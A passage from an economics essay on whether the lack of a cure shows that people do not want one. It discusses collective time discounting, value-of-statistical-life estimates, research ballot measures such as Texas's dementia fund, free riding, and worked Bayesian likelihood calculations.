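Medical research costs money now and brings benefits later, so how much a group spends on it depends on how patient its members are. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the fraction of a benefit's value that remains if it arrives a year later. Ivan's discount factor is 0.5, so a benefit next year is worth half as much to him as the same benefit now, and a benefit in two years is worth a quarter as much. Petra's is 0.9. They decide together by averaging the value each of them places on each option.

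| Benefit arrives | Ivan's weight | Petra's weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In one year | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| In two years | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| In three years | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 |

Together, Ivan and Petra discount the near future more steeply than the far future. A benefit loses 30% of its value over the first year, about 24% of what remains over the second and about 19% over the third. Ivan gives distant benefits so little weight that the average depends mostly on the weight Petra gives them.

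This makes the pair reverse their choice. Offered 10 units of benefit now or 14 next year, they take the 10, because the later 14 are worth only 14 × 0.70 = 9.8 to them now. If both options move one year later, they prefer the 14, because the 10 are worth 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 and the 14 are worth 14 × 0.53 = 7.42. Neither would reverse alone, since Ivan always prefers the earlier 10 and Petra always prefers the later 14.

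Now suppose the 10 is the benefit of spending a sum on hospitals in a given year, and the 14 is the benefit of spending it on research instead, which arrives a year later. Ivan and Petra agree to fund research next year. When next year comes, they average their values again, get 10 for hospitals and 9.8 for research, and put the research off for another year. They could keep doing this forever. An observer who saw only their budgets would think that neither of them wanted the research, though Petra would have funded it in the first year. The governments that voted to eradicate smallpox years before they paid for it behaved rather like this pair, although free riding between countries could also explain the delay.

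Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that other procedures besides averaging have this problem. They assumed that all members share the same stream of benefits, that each discounts it at a constant rate, and that their rates differ. Any way of combining their values into a single ranking must then either reverse itself over time, sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, or follow one member and ignore the rest. Voting does not help, because it can lead the group to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

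Giving the pair a single discount factor of 0.7, halfway between Ivan's and Petra's, would stop the reversals, but it would sometimes overrule both of them. Compare benefits of 20, 20 and 20 over three years with benefits of 24.8, 6 and 30:

| Discount factor | Value of 20, 20, 20 | Value of 24.8, 6, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan, 0.5 | 35.0 | 35.3 |
| Petra, 0.9 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Halfway, 0.7 | 43.8 | 43.7 |

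Ivan and Petra both prefer the uneven stream, Ivan because of its first year and Petra because of its last. But someone who discounted at 0.7 would choose the even one.

A researcher who averages the choices of a varied population may find a bias that none of its members has. Jackson and Yariv showed that if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weights on benefits now and one, two and three years from now are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and people often take it as a sign of weak self-control.

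Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that groups can avoid reversals if members' influence changes over time. Ivan and Petra start with half the say each. If each person's say is multiplied each year by their own discount factor (0.5 for Ivan and 0.9 for Petra), Ivan has about 36% of the say after one year and Petra about 64%. The 14 units, by then a year away, are worth about 10.6 to the pair, more than the 10 they could have at once, so they fund the research as planned.

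Whether real groups do this depends on whether their members stay the same. Millner and Heal imagine twin sisters who split an inheritance equally at 60. Ten years later, one has spent most of hers and the other has saved. Few people would think it fair to pool what is left and split it equally again, but a planner who always gave the sisters equal weight would do that. In a group that lasts, people can hold one another to the original bargain. But if each generation decides again how much of a country's oil to extract, there may be nobody left from the earlier generation to enforce its plan. Research budgets seem more like the oil case, because newly elected politicians can cancel their predecessors' programmes.

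The evidence for actual reversals is weaker than it looks. In Jackson and Yariv (2014), *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, volunteers chose streams of benefits on behalf of people with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the volunteers showed the same pattern as Ivan and Petra, and fewer than 2% were consistent by the study's definition. But Millner and Heal point out that the volunteers made each choice once, about fixed dates, and nobody asked them to reconsider later. The experiment is good evidence that people who choose for a mixed group discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, but it does not show that they would abandon their own plans.

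### What extra data can recover

An observer who knows more than totals can learn much more. In the fishing village, average purchases rose only from 9 fish per household to 9.5 when the price rose. But the gap between the households grew from 6 fish to 13, so an observer who also knew the gap could have inferred that one household bought more and the other bought less. *Beyond the Mean* proves more generally that the more an observer knows about how purchases vary between people, beyond their average, the more ways the data can contradict the assumption that people choose rationally.

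An observer who knows individual incomes can sometimes test whether people trade rationally without seeing what anyone buys. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, studied an economy in which people trade goods they already have. They derived conditions that prices, individual incomes and the total supply of each good must satisfy if rational people are trading in a market where supply equals demand.

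A two-person example shows how data can fail such a test. Ann and Bob each have $10 a year to spend for two years, and together they consume everything available.

| | Available | Price of a fish | Price of a loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 9 fish, 2 loaves | $2 | $1 |
| Second year | 2 fish, 9 loaves | $1 | $2 |

In the first year Ann can have bought at most two loaves, so she must have spent at least $8 on between four and five fish. In the second year she must have bought between four and five loaves and at most two fish. Her second-year basket would have cost at most $8 at first-year prices, so in the first year she turned down a cheaper basket that she chose a year later. Her first-year basket would also have cost at most $8 at second-year prices, so in the second year she turned down a cheaper basket that she had chosen the year before. The observer can therefore conclude, without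 having seen Ann or Bob shop, that no stable ranking on which more food is better than less could explain both of Ann's choices, or both of Bob's.

The conclusion depends on knowing their incomes. An observer who knew only the prices and the total supply could not rule out that Ann had $18 in the first year and $2 in the second, while Bob had the opposite. In that case, Ann could prefer fish and Bob bread, and both could be rational.

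Carvajal (2005) showed in *Testable restrictions of general equilibrium in production economies* that such tests still work if the economy also produces goods, even if the observer does not see how much. But according to Brown's *Three Lectures on The Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, these data cannot show whether prices would return to their earlier levels after a disturbance. The tests also check only whether some set of rational preferences could explain the data, and many different sets may do so.

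In 2009, Chiappori and Ekeland showed that an observer usually cannot recover each member's preferences from a household's total purchases without further assumptions, because different preferences can lead to the same purchases. Recovery is usually possible if the household is efficient, meaning that no member could gain without another losing, and if each member has at least one good that he or she does not consume.

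Suppose that in a married couple only the wife wears dresses and only the husband wears suits. If the couple start buying more dresses and fewer suits while prices and their total income stay the same, an observer has reason to think that the wife now controls more of the money. If they also start buying more fish, she probably likes fish more than he does. With enough variation in prices and income, the observer can work out both spouses' preferences without seeing who eats what.

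A group's behaviour can also be informative if a planner always shares out income to maximise a fixed measure of social welfare. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, explains that the group then buys what a single consumer with the planner's preferences would buy. An observer could learn the planner's preferences from the group's purchases, but the planner might not care about the members the way they care about themselves.

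These methods are hard to apply to an uncured disease. They compare what people do at different prices or incomes, but nobody can buy a cure that does not exist, and the disease is uncured in every year the observer studies. Their assumption of efficiency is an even bigger problem. A married couple may come close to efficiency because they can bargain with each other. But suppose a million people would each gain $80 from funding a cure together, and they keep their money because of free riding. They have missed a chance to make them all better off, yet an observer who assumed they were efficient would have to conclude that the cure was not worth its cost to them.

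## People's own choices, and the case that they care less than they say

People cannot buy a cure that does not exist, but they often trade money for small changes in their own risk of dying. A worker who accepts lower pay for a safer job gets all of the extra safety herself, and she cannot rely on others to pay for it. Because free riding cannot distort her choice, that choice is better evidence of what she wants than a research budget is.

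### What people want in return for risking their lives

Economists summarise such choices in the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Newbold, Dockins and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses of the value per statistical life*. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying next year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore $10 million, although nobody in it has agreed to die for that amount.

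Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. Researchers use data on pay and death rates in different jobs to estimate how much more the dangerous jobs pay, after allowing for region, union membership and other things that affect wages. Suppose two roofing jobs are identical except that one kills one more worker in 10,000 each year and pays $800 a year more. The estimate is then $800 divided by 1/10,000, or $8 million.

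The U.S. Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million (for 2025), up from $9.1 million for 2012, because it adjusts the figure for prices and incomes. Academic reviews tend to give lower values. Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, combined several earlier reviews and got a central value of $8.0 million in 2019 dollars, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. The department's figure for 2019 was $10.9 million, which according to Banzhaf came from nine wage studies dating from 1997 to 2003. Newbold and colleagues pooled 113 estimates and also suggested about $8 million, with a range of $6 million to $10 million.

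All these figures may be too high, because researchers are less likely to report negative or statistically insignificant estimates. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012) calculated in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?* that correcting for this cuts the average wage-based value by 70–80%. But Newbold and colleagues note that later reviews found little of this bias in studies that used a newer American census of deaths at work. Their own corrections varied, and some lowered their estimate to about $6 million.

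The economist Peter Dorman goes further and argues that there is no good evidence that workers get higher wages for dangerous work. Gelman (2026), in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, agrees with him. Readers of Gelman's post pointed to newer studies that do find extra pay for risk, including one on fishing crews in Alaska. Someone replied that this study had not properly separated the danger of fishing in bad weather from its unpleasantness. Even if Dorman is right, workers may still value their lives highly, since they may not know the risks or may have no better job to go to.

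The figure also depends on whose choices the researchers study. In *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021) used the US Army's reenlistment bonuses from 2002 to 2010 and found average values of only $500,000 to $900,000. People who mind danger less are more likely to be soldiers. People with Alzheimer's also differ from the workers in wage studies. They are much older, and they may dread losing their minds more than a fall from a roof.

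Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone based a well-known estimate of what the public would pay to prevent a death on state policy rather than individuals' own choices. They studied American states that raised the speed limit on rural motorways from 55 to 65 miles an hour after 1987. They calculated that drivers in these states saved about 125,000 hours, worth $1.54 million at average wages, for each extra death. They argued that the states must have valued the time more than the lives, so the public would pay at most $1.54 million to prevent a death. Gelman objected that states do not have values, and that nobody can read the public's preferences directly from a policy that legislators negotiated. Doing so is the same mistake as inferring from an uncured disease that people do not want a cure.

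Official policy can drift far from people's own choices. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the lives that its rules on fine particles and ozone would save, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency, which had previously used a figure of about $11 million per life, said its past estimates were too uncertain. The change did not mean that workers had become more willing to risk their lives.

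In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel used the value of a statistical life to estimate what Americans would gain from lower death rates. They worked out what an extra year of life is worth to people at each age, then applied this to the years gained. By their estimate, a permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans, and a complete cure about $50 trillion. On these figures, a $100 billion research programme would be worth its cost if it had a one-in-five chance of producing the 1% fall and otherwise achieved nothing.

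These totals add up what each person's own longer life is worth to her, as Samuelson's condition requires, so they do not depend on anyone caring about strangers. The errors in the wage studies also affect these totals. If the true values are 70–80% lower, the 1% fall would be worth $100 billion to $150 billion, which is still more than twice the yearly budget of the National Institutes of Health.

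### Ballot measures that make everyone pay

Wages show what people will give up for their own safety, but not what they will pay for research. Votes on research funds are better evidence of that, because everybody pays if a measure passes. American voters have decided several such measures.

| Vote | Research | Sum | In favour | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2004 | Stem cells | $3 billion | 59% | Borrowing |
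| New Jersey, 2007 | Stem cells | $450 million | 47% | Borrowing |
| Texas, 2007 | Cancer | $3 billion | 61% | Borrowing |
| California, 2020 | Stem cells | $5.5 billion | 51% | Borrowing |
| Texas, 2025 | Dementia | $3 billion | 70% | State surplus |

Four of the five measures passed, though voters were deciding about more than cures. By 2004 President Bush had restricted federal money for research on stem cells from embryos, so Californians could vote yes as a protest. Support was lower in 2020, perhaps because that reason was gone and critics complained that the first $3 billion had produced few treatments. In New Jersey, opponents attacked both the use of embryos and the state's heavy debts. Texans seem to have been satisfied with their cancer institute, since 64% of voters in 2019 let it borrow another $3 billion despite a scandal over how it had awarded some grants.

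Borrowing hides the cost of a measure from voters. California's $5.5 billion will cost about $7.8 billion with interest, which the state expected to repay at about $260 million a year for 30 years. That is less than $7 a year for each Californian, and no tax rose on the day the measure passed. A yes voter may have thought the research was free. Even if she worked out the cost correctly, her vote shows only that she valued the research, including its benefits to others, at $7 a year or more.

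Texas funded dementia research from general revenue instead of borrowing. The amendment, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, orders the state comptroller to transfer $3 billion. According to Alliance for Patient Access' *Texas Invests in the Future of Dementia Research*, the money comes from an existing surplus and needs no new taxes. This hides the cost in a different way than borrowing does. The state could have returned the $3 billion, about $95 for each Texan, to taxpayers, but the ballot did not offer voters a choice between the research and a refund.

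A single vote among nearly 3 million also has almost no chance of deciding the result. A Texan who liked the sound of a cure could vote yes with almost no effect on whether her $95 was spent, so her vote is weak evidence in some of the same ways as a survey answer. Only about one in six registered voters took part. Some people who voted no did want a cure. Texas Policy Research's *Dementia Prevention Proposition Still on Hold After Court Ruling* opposed the measure because it commits billions of dollars outside the normal budget process, an objection that someone who dreads dementia could share.

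Still, 70% is a large majority, and the research institute it approved does not yet exist. Two voters sued to overturn the result, claiming that 251 of the state's 254 counties had used voting machines that nobody had properly tested. The state says the machines were tested. The governor said he would not certify the vote until the lawsuit ended, according to KSAT's *Despite court win, Texas dementia fund still paused from going into effect* (2026). In February 2026 a judge ruled that the voters had no standing to sue, as Bloomberg Law's *Texas $3 Billion Dementia Research Fund Survives Voter Challenge* (2026) reports, and they appealed.

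In November 2026 the appeal was still undecided and Texas had spent none of the money, according to The Texas Tribune's *A $3 billion dementia fund languishes a year after Texas voters approved it* (2026). The legislature had passed a law to stop lawsuits from blocking amendments in this way, but it took effect a month too late. Texas would also have spent nothing from the fund if 70% had voted no, so its spending alone doesn't show what voters wanted.

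Brian Harrison, a Republican legislator who opposed the fund, has since filed a bill that would ask voters to abolish it and use the money for property tax relief. Harrison says he would love to find a cure for dementia but wants the government to give people their money back. If that vote takes place, it will be better evidence than the 2025 vote of what Texans would give up for dementia research, because the ballot will name the alternative.

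### Cheap steps that people do not take

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that people care less about cures than they say. They give little money to medical research, ignore cheap ways to protect their own health, and re-elect politicians who neglect the future. They also manage to organise for things that matter to them, such as wars and religions.

Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan's argument, which Zvi criticised, starts from the premise that people who pass up an easy way to get something do not want it much. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Hanson describe patients who were about to have dangerous surgery. Only 8% would pay $50 to see the death rates of local surgeons and hospitals, even though those rates varied threefold. Simler and Hanson argue that people use medicine partly to show that they care about one another, and that they care less about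 health itself than they think.

Free riding cannot explain why a patient refuses to pay $50, because she alone would benefit. It also cannot explain why some people who cut artificial stone for kitchen counters work without proper protection. Breathing the dust for years can destroy their lungs, and a respirator costs about $100. A reader of Gelman's post quoted a news report that safety officials had visited more than a hundred workshops over six months and seen nobody wearing proper protection during the most dangerous tasks.

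Zvi's objection that people are often inefficient at getting what they want applies to Caplan's example of employers, who say they want clever staff but look at school records instead of giving cheap intelligence tests. Zvi agreed that most employers do not want cleverness beyond a certain point, but he still thought the argument was bad, since an employer might avoid the tests only because they are slightly awkward or carry unknown risks. Hanson had also argued that people must care little about the distant future, since they do not save money to help it. Zvi answered that they have good reason to doubt that the money would survive, escape confiscation and buy anything useful.

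Ignorance explains some of the patients' behaviour too. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein reported in 1998 that only 12% of the heart-bypass patients they surveyed in Pennsylvania had heard before their operations that the state published death rates for surgeons and hospitals. But ignorance cannot explain why patients who had just heard about such figures would not pay $50 for them. Some may have trusted the doctor who referred them or thought it was too late to change surgeons, and others probably did not want to think about dying.

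The stone cutters are a harder case. Suppose a $100 respirator lowers a worker's risk of death by one in 1,000 a year. At $8 million per statistical life, that protection is worth $8,000 a year to him, 80 times the respirator's price. If he refuses to wear it only because he puts a low value on his life, that value must be less than $100,000, far below what the wage studies imply. Discomfort would explain some of the gap. The reader who raised the case also suggested that no single day's dust seems to matter and that men may not want to look afraid. This reader has a small workshop and knows the danger of dust, but is constantly tempted to skip the mask "just this one time".

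Another of Zvi's readers defended a weaker version of the argument, that people who pass up a simple step may not be indifferent to the goal but must care about other things more than they claim. Zvi objected that people do not have a fixed amount of caring to divide up. That is a fair objection to measuring how much someone cares, but the man who will not wear a respirator is still acting on comfort and habit, even if he would be horrified to learn that he had lung disease. Refusing a simple, effective and familiar precaution is good evidence of how someone trades safety against comfort from day to day, and weaker evidence of how much he wants to live.

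*Revealed Preference is a Very Strong Normative Prior* (Oliboni, 2026) argues that outsiders are too quick to blame people's choices on ignorance or weakness. Suppose a campaign teaches poor families that lead in paint harms children, and the families pass a test on the subject but keep buying leaded paint. Oliboni suggests that the families may know something the campaigners do not. Leaded paint is cheaper, and the families may be using it on roofs and other places children never touch.

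The example supports trusting people's choices, but it undermines the conclusion that they do not care. If the families put the paint only on roofs, a campaigner who took their purchases as a sign of indifference to their children's health would have misunderstood the choice they faced. Oliboni also argues that firms selling unleaded paint already have a strong incentive to persuade people to switch, so if they have failed, persuasion is probably too expensive. This argument does not apply to uncured diseases, because no firm has a cure to sell.

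### Small gifts and short-sighted voters

People also show what they care about by what they give away. Giving USA, the standard annual estimate of American charity, puts total gifts in 2024 at $592.5 billion, of which about $146.5 billion went to religion and $60.5 billion to health. The health gifts come to less than $180 per American, and they include money for hospitals and patient care as well as research. A sceptic will say that people who gave so much to religion could have given more to medical research if they had wanted to.

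The comparison with churches is weaker than it looks, because churchgoers get a building, a service and a community that depend on their own congregation's gifts. The woman deciding whether to give $20 to medical research gets almost nothing back, however much she wants the cure. She has also already paid for research through her taxes. Her small gifts are therefore poor evidence of how much she wants a cure for herself, though they do suggest that her generosity has limits.

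The sceptic can also point to voting, which doesn't require anyone to give money away. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared government spending on disasters in American counties with how those counties voted for president. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. Medical research resembles preparation because its benefits arrive years after the politicians who funded it have left office.

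This finding is strong evidence that voters give politicians too little reason to prevent harm, but weaker evidence that voters do not mind being flooded. A family that receives a relief cheque can reward the government at the next election, but the same family may never learn that a stronger drain kept its house dry. To reward prevention, voters would have to notice the disasters they avoided, and hardly anyone does. They would also have to gather this information for a vote that will almost certainly not change the result.

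### Whether political competition gives people what they want

Some economists think democracies correct such failures. Donald Wittman argued in *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989) that politicians compete for votes much as firms compete for customers, so a politician who passes up a chance to make voters better off will lose to one who takes it. Gary Becker reached a partly similar conclusion in 1983 from competition between pressure groups. He reasoned that the losers from a wasteful policy lose more than the winners gain, so they have more reason to fight it than the winners have to defend it. George Stigler argued in 1992 that institutions that fail to serve their purpose do not last in a world of rational people.

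If they are right, an uncured disease is stronger evidence of what people want than it seems. A million people who each value a cure at $100 would accept a $20 tax to fund it, and any candidate who offered it could win their votes. If no candidate does so for decades, perhaps people do not think the cure is worth the tax.

The Texas dementia fund partly supports this view. Dan Patrick, a conservative Republican, saw that the cause was popular. Legislators from both parties supported it, and voters approved it easily. The dementia institute copies the state's cancer institute and can award up to $300 million a year (Watson, 2026, *Moonshot Funding for Dementia*). But Texans waited 18 years after the cancer vote to vote on dementia, and a lawsuit by two people has delayed the result for at least another year. Even if competition eventually brings voters what they want, an observer who looks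 too early won't see it.

Becker's theory also gives the sceptic less support than it seems to. In his model, policy depends on how much pressure each group exerts, and some groups organise more easily than others. Drug companies and hospitals can hire lobbyists, while most of the people who will get Alzheimer's in 2050 are hard to recruit because they do not yet know they will get it. The resulting policy may therefore be quite different from one that balances what the members of these groups want.

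Even an efficient policy would not reveal what each person wants. Caplan (2010) criticised Hanson for saying that economic efficiency gets "us all more of what we want", because some people will always prefer the status quo to the efficient outcome. Hanson answered that gains and losses from many policies tend to cancel out, and Caplan replied that they do not do so for everyone. For example, a tax-funded cure for a disease of old age could be worth far more than it costs while making a poor 25-year-old with other worries slightly worse off. An observer could not tell from the cure alone whether he had wanted it.

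Caplan is one of Wittman's best-known critics. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argued that democracies often choose bad policies because voters hold mistaken beliefs about economics, and that voters keep these beliefs because being wrong has almost no consequences for any one of them. Voters who misunderstand medical research bear almost none of the cost of a bad budget, so they have less reason to correct their mistake than an employer who loses money on a bad hire after refusing to use a cheap test. Someone who accepts Caplan's reasoning about individuals should therefore be reluctant to apply it to countries.

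### Wars, churches and the polio vaccine

Large groups of people sometimes make enormous sacrifices for a shared goal. About 2.5 million men volunteered for the British army in the First World War before conscription began in 1916, though no single soldier could expect to change the result. Believers have built cathedrals that took longer than a lifetime to finish. The sceptic argues that people could do the same for a cure if they cared enough.

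In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to what doctors diagnosed as polio, founded a charity to fight the disease. Millions of Americans sent it dimes or gave to volunteers who came to their doors, though any one of them could have given nothing and still benefited from the research it funded. The money paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's vaccine and for its trial, which involved about 1.8 million children. The vaccine proved effective in 1955.

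The polio campaign is the best evidence against a purely self-interested theory of free riding, and it makes the absence of such a campaign for another disease slight evidence that people care less about that disease. Parents' dread of polio in the 1940s helped bring in donations, but the charity also made giving easy and visible. A mother who refused a neighbour at the door had to do so in person, and one who had seen the whole street give could expect others to do their part. Most people who are willing to give when others do would give under those conditions. The same people might give nothing to fight an equally dreaded disease if its charity sent them a letter.

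Armies and churches both fit Olson's account of how large groups organise. Governments fund wars with taxes and punish deserters, and the British volunteers had neighbours who shamed men for staying at home. Churches offer members friendship, status and, in many faiths, a reward after death that free riders won't share. People's willingness to fight or pray is therefore not a fair measure of how hard they would work for a cure they wanted just as much.

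People's tolerance of bad institutions is weak evidence that they don't mind the results, because reform is itself a public good. A sceptic may answer that people could build such methods for medical research too, by demanding better patents, prizes for cures, or more votes like the one in Texas. But suppose a better way of funding research would be worth $100 to every American, or $34 billion in total, and a year of full-time campaigning would raise its chance of becoming law by one in 10,000. The year's work would be worth $3.4 million to the country and one cent to the campaigner. Most people will leave the work to somebody else, however much they dislike the present system.

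Some people do campaign. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son has type 1 diabetes, led the campaign for California's first stem cell measure. His case weakens the reply, because a few people like him are enough in a state that lets citizens put proposals on the ballot. If nobody made a proposal in such a state, that would be better evidence of indifference than if nobody made one in a country where only the government can call a vote. But it would still mainly be evidence that nobody with enough money and time had taken up the cause.

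### Whether people accept death from old age

Governments and charities spend very little on research to slow ageing itself, though ageing contributes to most deaths in rich countries. In an online exchange, one writer asked whether this means people do not much mind dying of old age. The writer added that people also neglect habits that would lengthen their lives considerably, and that their choices suggest they care much more about children living full lives than about old people avoiding ageing.

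A defender of the public replied that the small budget is misleading because of how people label research. Ageing results from many kinds of damage, and much ordinary medical research tries to keep older people healthy. Campaigns against smoking slowed damage to people's lungs, though nobody called them anti-ageing programmes. The defender predicted that if a treatment clearly slowed ageing, most people would pay a lot for it and governments would come under pressure to subsidise it. Explicit support is low partly because nobody has yet shown that such a treatment works.

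This partly persuaded the first writer, who now accepted that society shows substantial concern for older people's survival. The writer still thought people would say a child's or young adult's death matters perhaps five to ten times as much as an old person missing the chance to live to 130. But the writer doubted that healthcare spending would reflect any such ratio, because spending is "all over the place". The writer also noted that if spending reveals what society wants, Americans must care a great deal about preserving their existing government, since they spend so much on it.

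The defender is right about labels. Cancer is mostly a disease of older people, so the difference between the budgets for cancer and anti-ageing research reflects how research is labelled as much as what people want. The prediction about a future treatment is also plausible, given how quickly people took up effective weight-loss drugs. But many people say they would not want to live to 130 even in good health, and free riding cannot explain their reluctance. For them, the small budget may partly reflect a real preference, though that preference could change if they saw healthy people of 110.

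Unhealthy habits are better evidence than the budget, because people who exercise get the benefit themselves. But this evidence has the same limit as the case of the stone cutters. Someone who sits on the sofa every evening shows that she values the next half hour of comfort more than a distant gain in health. An observer can't infer from this how much she would pay for a pill that gave her ten more healthy years without the exercise.

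### How little people will pay to save strangers

The case that people care less than they say is strongest for concern about strangers. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, estimates that the most effective ones can save a life for roughly $5,000, for example by distributing mosquito nets. A donor's $5,000 can do good even if nobody else gives and there is no scientific breakthrough.

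Suppose a well-off woman values small risks to her own life at $8 million per statistical life, so she would pay $5,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,600 chance of dying. If she knows and believes GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 would save a stranger's life, and keeps the money, she cares at least as much about that small risk to herself as about saving the stranger for certain. A stranger's life is therefore worth at most 1/1,600 as much to her as her own. Even if the true value of a statistical life is only $1.6 million, the fraction is at most 1/320.

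Most people have never faced this choice so clearly. Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported in 2020 that ordinary Americans thought the most effective charities for the global poor were only about 1.5 times as effective as average ones, while experts estimated about 100 times. Some people distrust charities, or think that helping strangers is mainly a job for governments. These excuses apply less to people who have studied the evidence and accept it, yet many of them also keep most of their money.

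Someone who cares this little about strangers will hardly ever give to medical research, even when it is an excellent investment. If she values a benefit to a stranger at 1/1,600 of the same benefit to herself, then giving a dollar to a charity that turns it into $1,000 of benefit for strangers is worth only about 63 cents to her. She could still be desperate for a cure for her own family.

A Texan with the same attitude to strangers could still sincerely vote for the dementia fund. If it passes, her share of the cost is about $95, and the fund pays for $3 billion of research into a disease that she or her parents may develop. Donating $95 to a laboratory herself would add only $95 of research.

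## How far to discount an outcome: a worked calculation

An observer who knows about free riding, politics and hard science still has to decide how much an uncured disease should change her mind about what people want. A simple probability model can help. Its probabilities are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones, so the model is mainly useful for finding out which probabilities matter.

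### A model with two links

A cure needs funding and then scientific success. If the chance of success does not depend on why somebody funded the research, the chance of having no cure is

P(no cure | preference) = 1 − P(funded | preference) × P(success).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(funded | preference) is the chance that somebody funds the research, given what people want.

Suppose an observer is 80% confident that people strongly want a cure for some disease. She naively puts the probability of a cure at 0.9 if they do and 0.1 if they don't. Then no cure comes. The probability of that was 0.1 if people strongly want a cure and 0.9 if they don't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Because the ratio is below 1, it counts against the hypothesis that people strongly want a cure. Her 80% confidence equals odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying these by the ratio gives odds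 of about 0.44 to 1, or a probability of 31%.

A second observer also starts at 80%, but she considers the two links separately. She thinks the research has a 0.3 chance of being funded if people strongly want the cure and a 0.1 chance if they do not, since governments sometimes fund research for other reasons, such as local jobs. She gives funded research a 0.1 chance of success. She therefore puts the chance of no cure at 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97 if people strongly want one and 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 if they do not.

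| Illustrative figures | Naive observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure if people strongly want one | 90% | 3% |
| Chance of a cure if they do not | 10% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio when no cure comes | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Belief that people strongly want a cure, starting from 80% | 31% | 79.7% |

Both observers did the arithmetic correctly, but the naive one started from the mistaken assumption that a cure people strongly wanted would almost certainly exist by now.

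A cure would have been much stronger evidence than the lack of one. The second observer thought a cure unlikely in either case, but three times as likely if people strongly wanted one (3% against 1%). That likelihood ratio of 3 would have raised her belief from 80% to 92%.

Some philosophers think missing evidence should count against a hypothesis when an observer would strongly expect to find it if the hypothesis were true. Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that researchers who study the distant past draw conclusions from missing evidence even though they seldom expect to find any. Similarly, the second observer never expected a cure, but the calculation still gives the missing cure a little weight because a cure was slightly more likely if people wanted one.

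### When the science is easy

If funded research had a 0.9 chance of success instead of 0.1, the lack of a cure would be stronger evidence of indifference. The likelihood ratio would be 0.73/0.91, or 0.80, and the second observer's belief would fall to 76%. That is still a small change, because the research would probably go unfunded even if people strongly wanted a cure.

The next table compares her funding figures with those for a country where research always gets money if people strongly want the cure and never does otherwise. It shows her belief that people strongly want the cure after none comes, again starting from 80%.

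| Illustrative figures | Success 0.1 | Success 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding 0.3 if people want the cure, 0.1 if not | 79.7% | 76% |
| Funding 1 if people want the cure, 0 if not | 78% | 29% |

Her belief falls a long way only if the science is easy and funding follows preferences closely. If the science is hard, as is roughly the case for an HIV vaccine, she barely needs to estimate how well politics works, because even perfect politics would lower her belief only to 78%. Her estimate of the politics matters a great deal if the science is easy, so she should spend her time on it in that case.

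The chance of success also depends on how long researchers have been trying. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of waiting for a bus on a line with frequent service. If no bus comes in thirty minutes, the line has probably stopped running, but one minute without a bus is very weak evidence of that. Suppose funded research has a 1% chance of finding a cure each year. After ten years the total chance of success is just under 10%, about the figure in the model. After a hundred years it is 63%, and the lack of a cure should lower the second observer's belief to 78%. If the decision to fund was made once, at the start, her belief should never fall below 76%, however long she waits, because the research may never have been funded.

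### Fifty uncured diseases

Weak evidence can add up. Suppose people either strongly want cures for fifty diseases or do not much want any of them, and all fifty are uncured. If the second observer treats the diseases as independent, she raises the ratio of 0.98 to the fiftieth power, which gives about 0.36. Her belief that people strongly want the cures then falls from 80% to 59%. With two hundred diseases it would fall to 6%.

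The first of two problems with this is that a list of uncured diseases leaves out the cured ones. A cure has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it takes about 54 uncured diseases to cancel out one cure. Adding one cured disease to the fifty would bring her back up to 81%. A list that leaves out smallpox and stomach ulcers therefore makes people look more indifferent than they are.

The other problem is that the diseases are not independent, because the same institutions decide whether to fund research on all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that these institutions ignore people's preferences about every disease. If they do, research on each disease has a 0.1 chance of funding whatever people want. If they do not, it has a 0.5 chance if people strongly want cures and a 0.1 chance if they do not. For a single disease, this averages out to the same 0.3 and 0.1 as before, so one uncured disease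 still takes her belief to 79.7%. But for fifty diseases the probabilities are

if people strongly want cures: 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰ + 0.5 × 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.34

if they do not: 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61.

The likelihood ratio is now about 0.56, and her belief falls only to 69%. Most of what she learns is about the institutions:

| Illustrative figures | Before | After fifty uncured diseases |
|---|---|---|
| People strongly want cures and institutions respond | 40% | 8% |
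| People strongly want cures and institutions ignore them | 40% | 61% |
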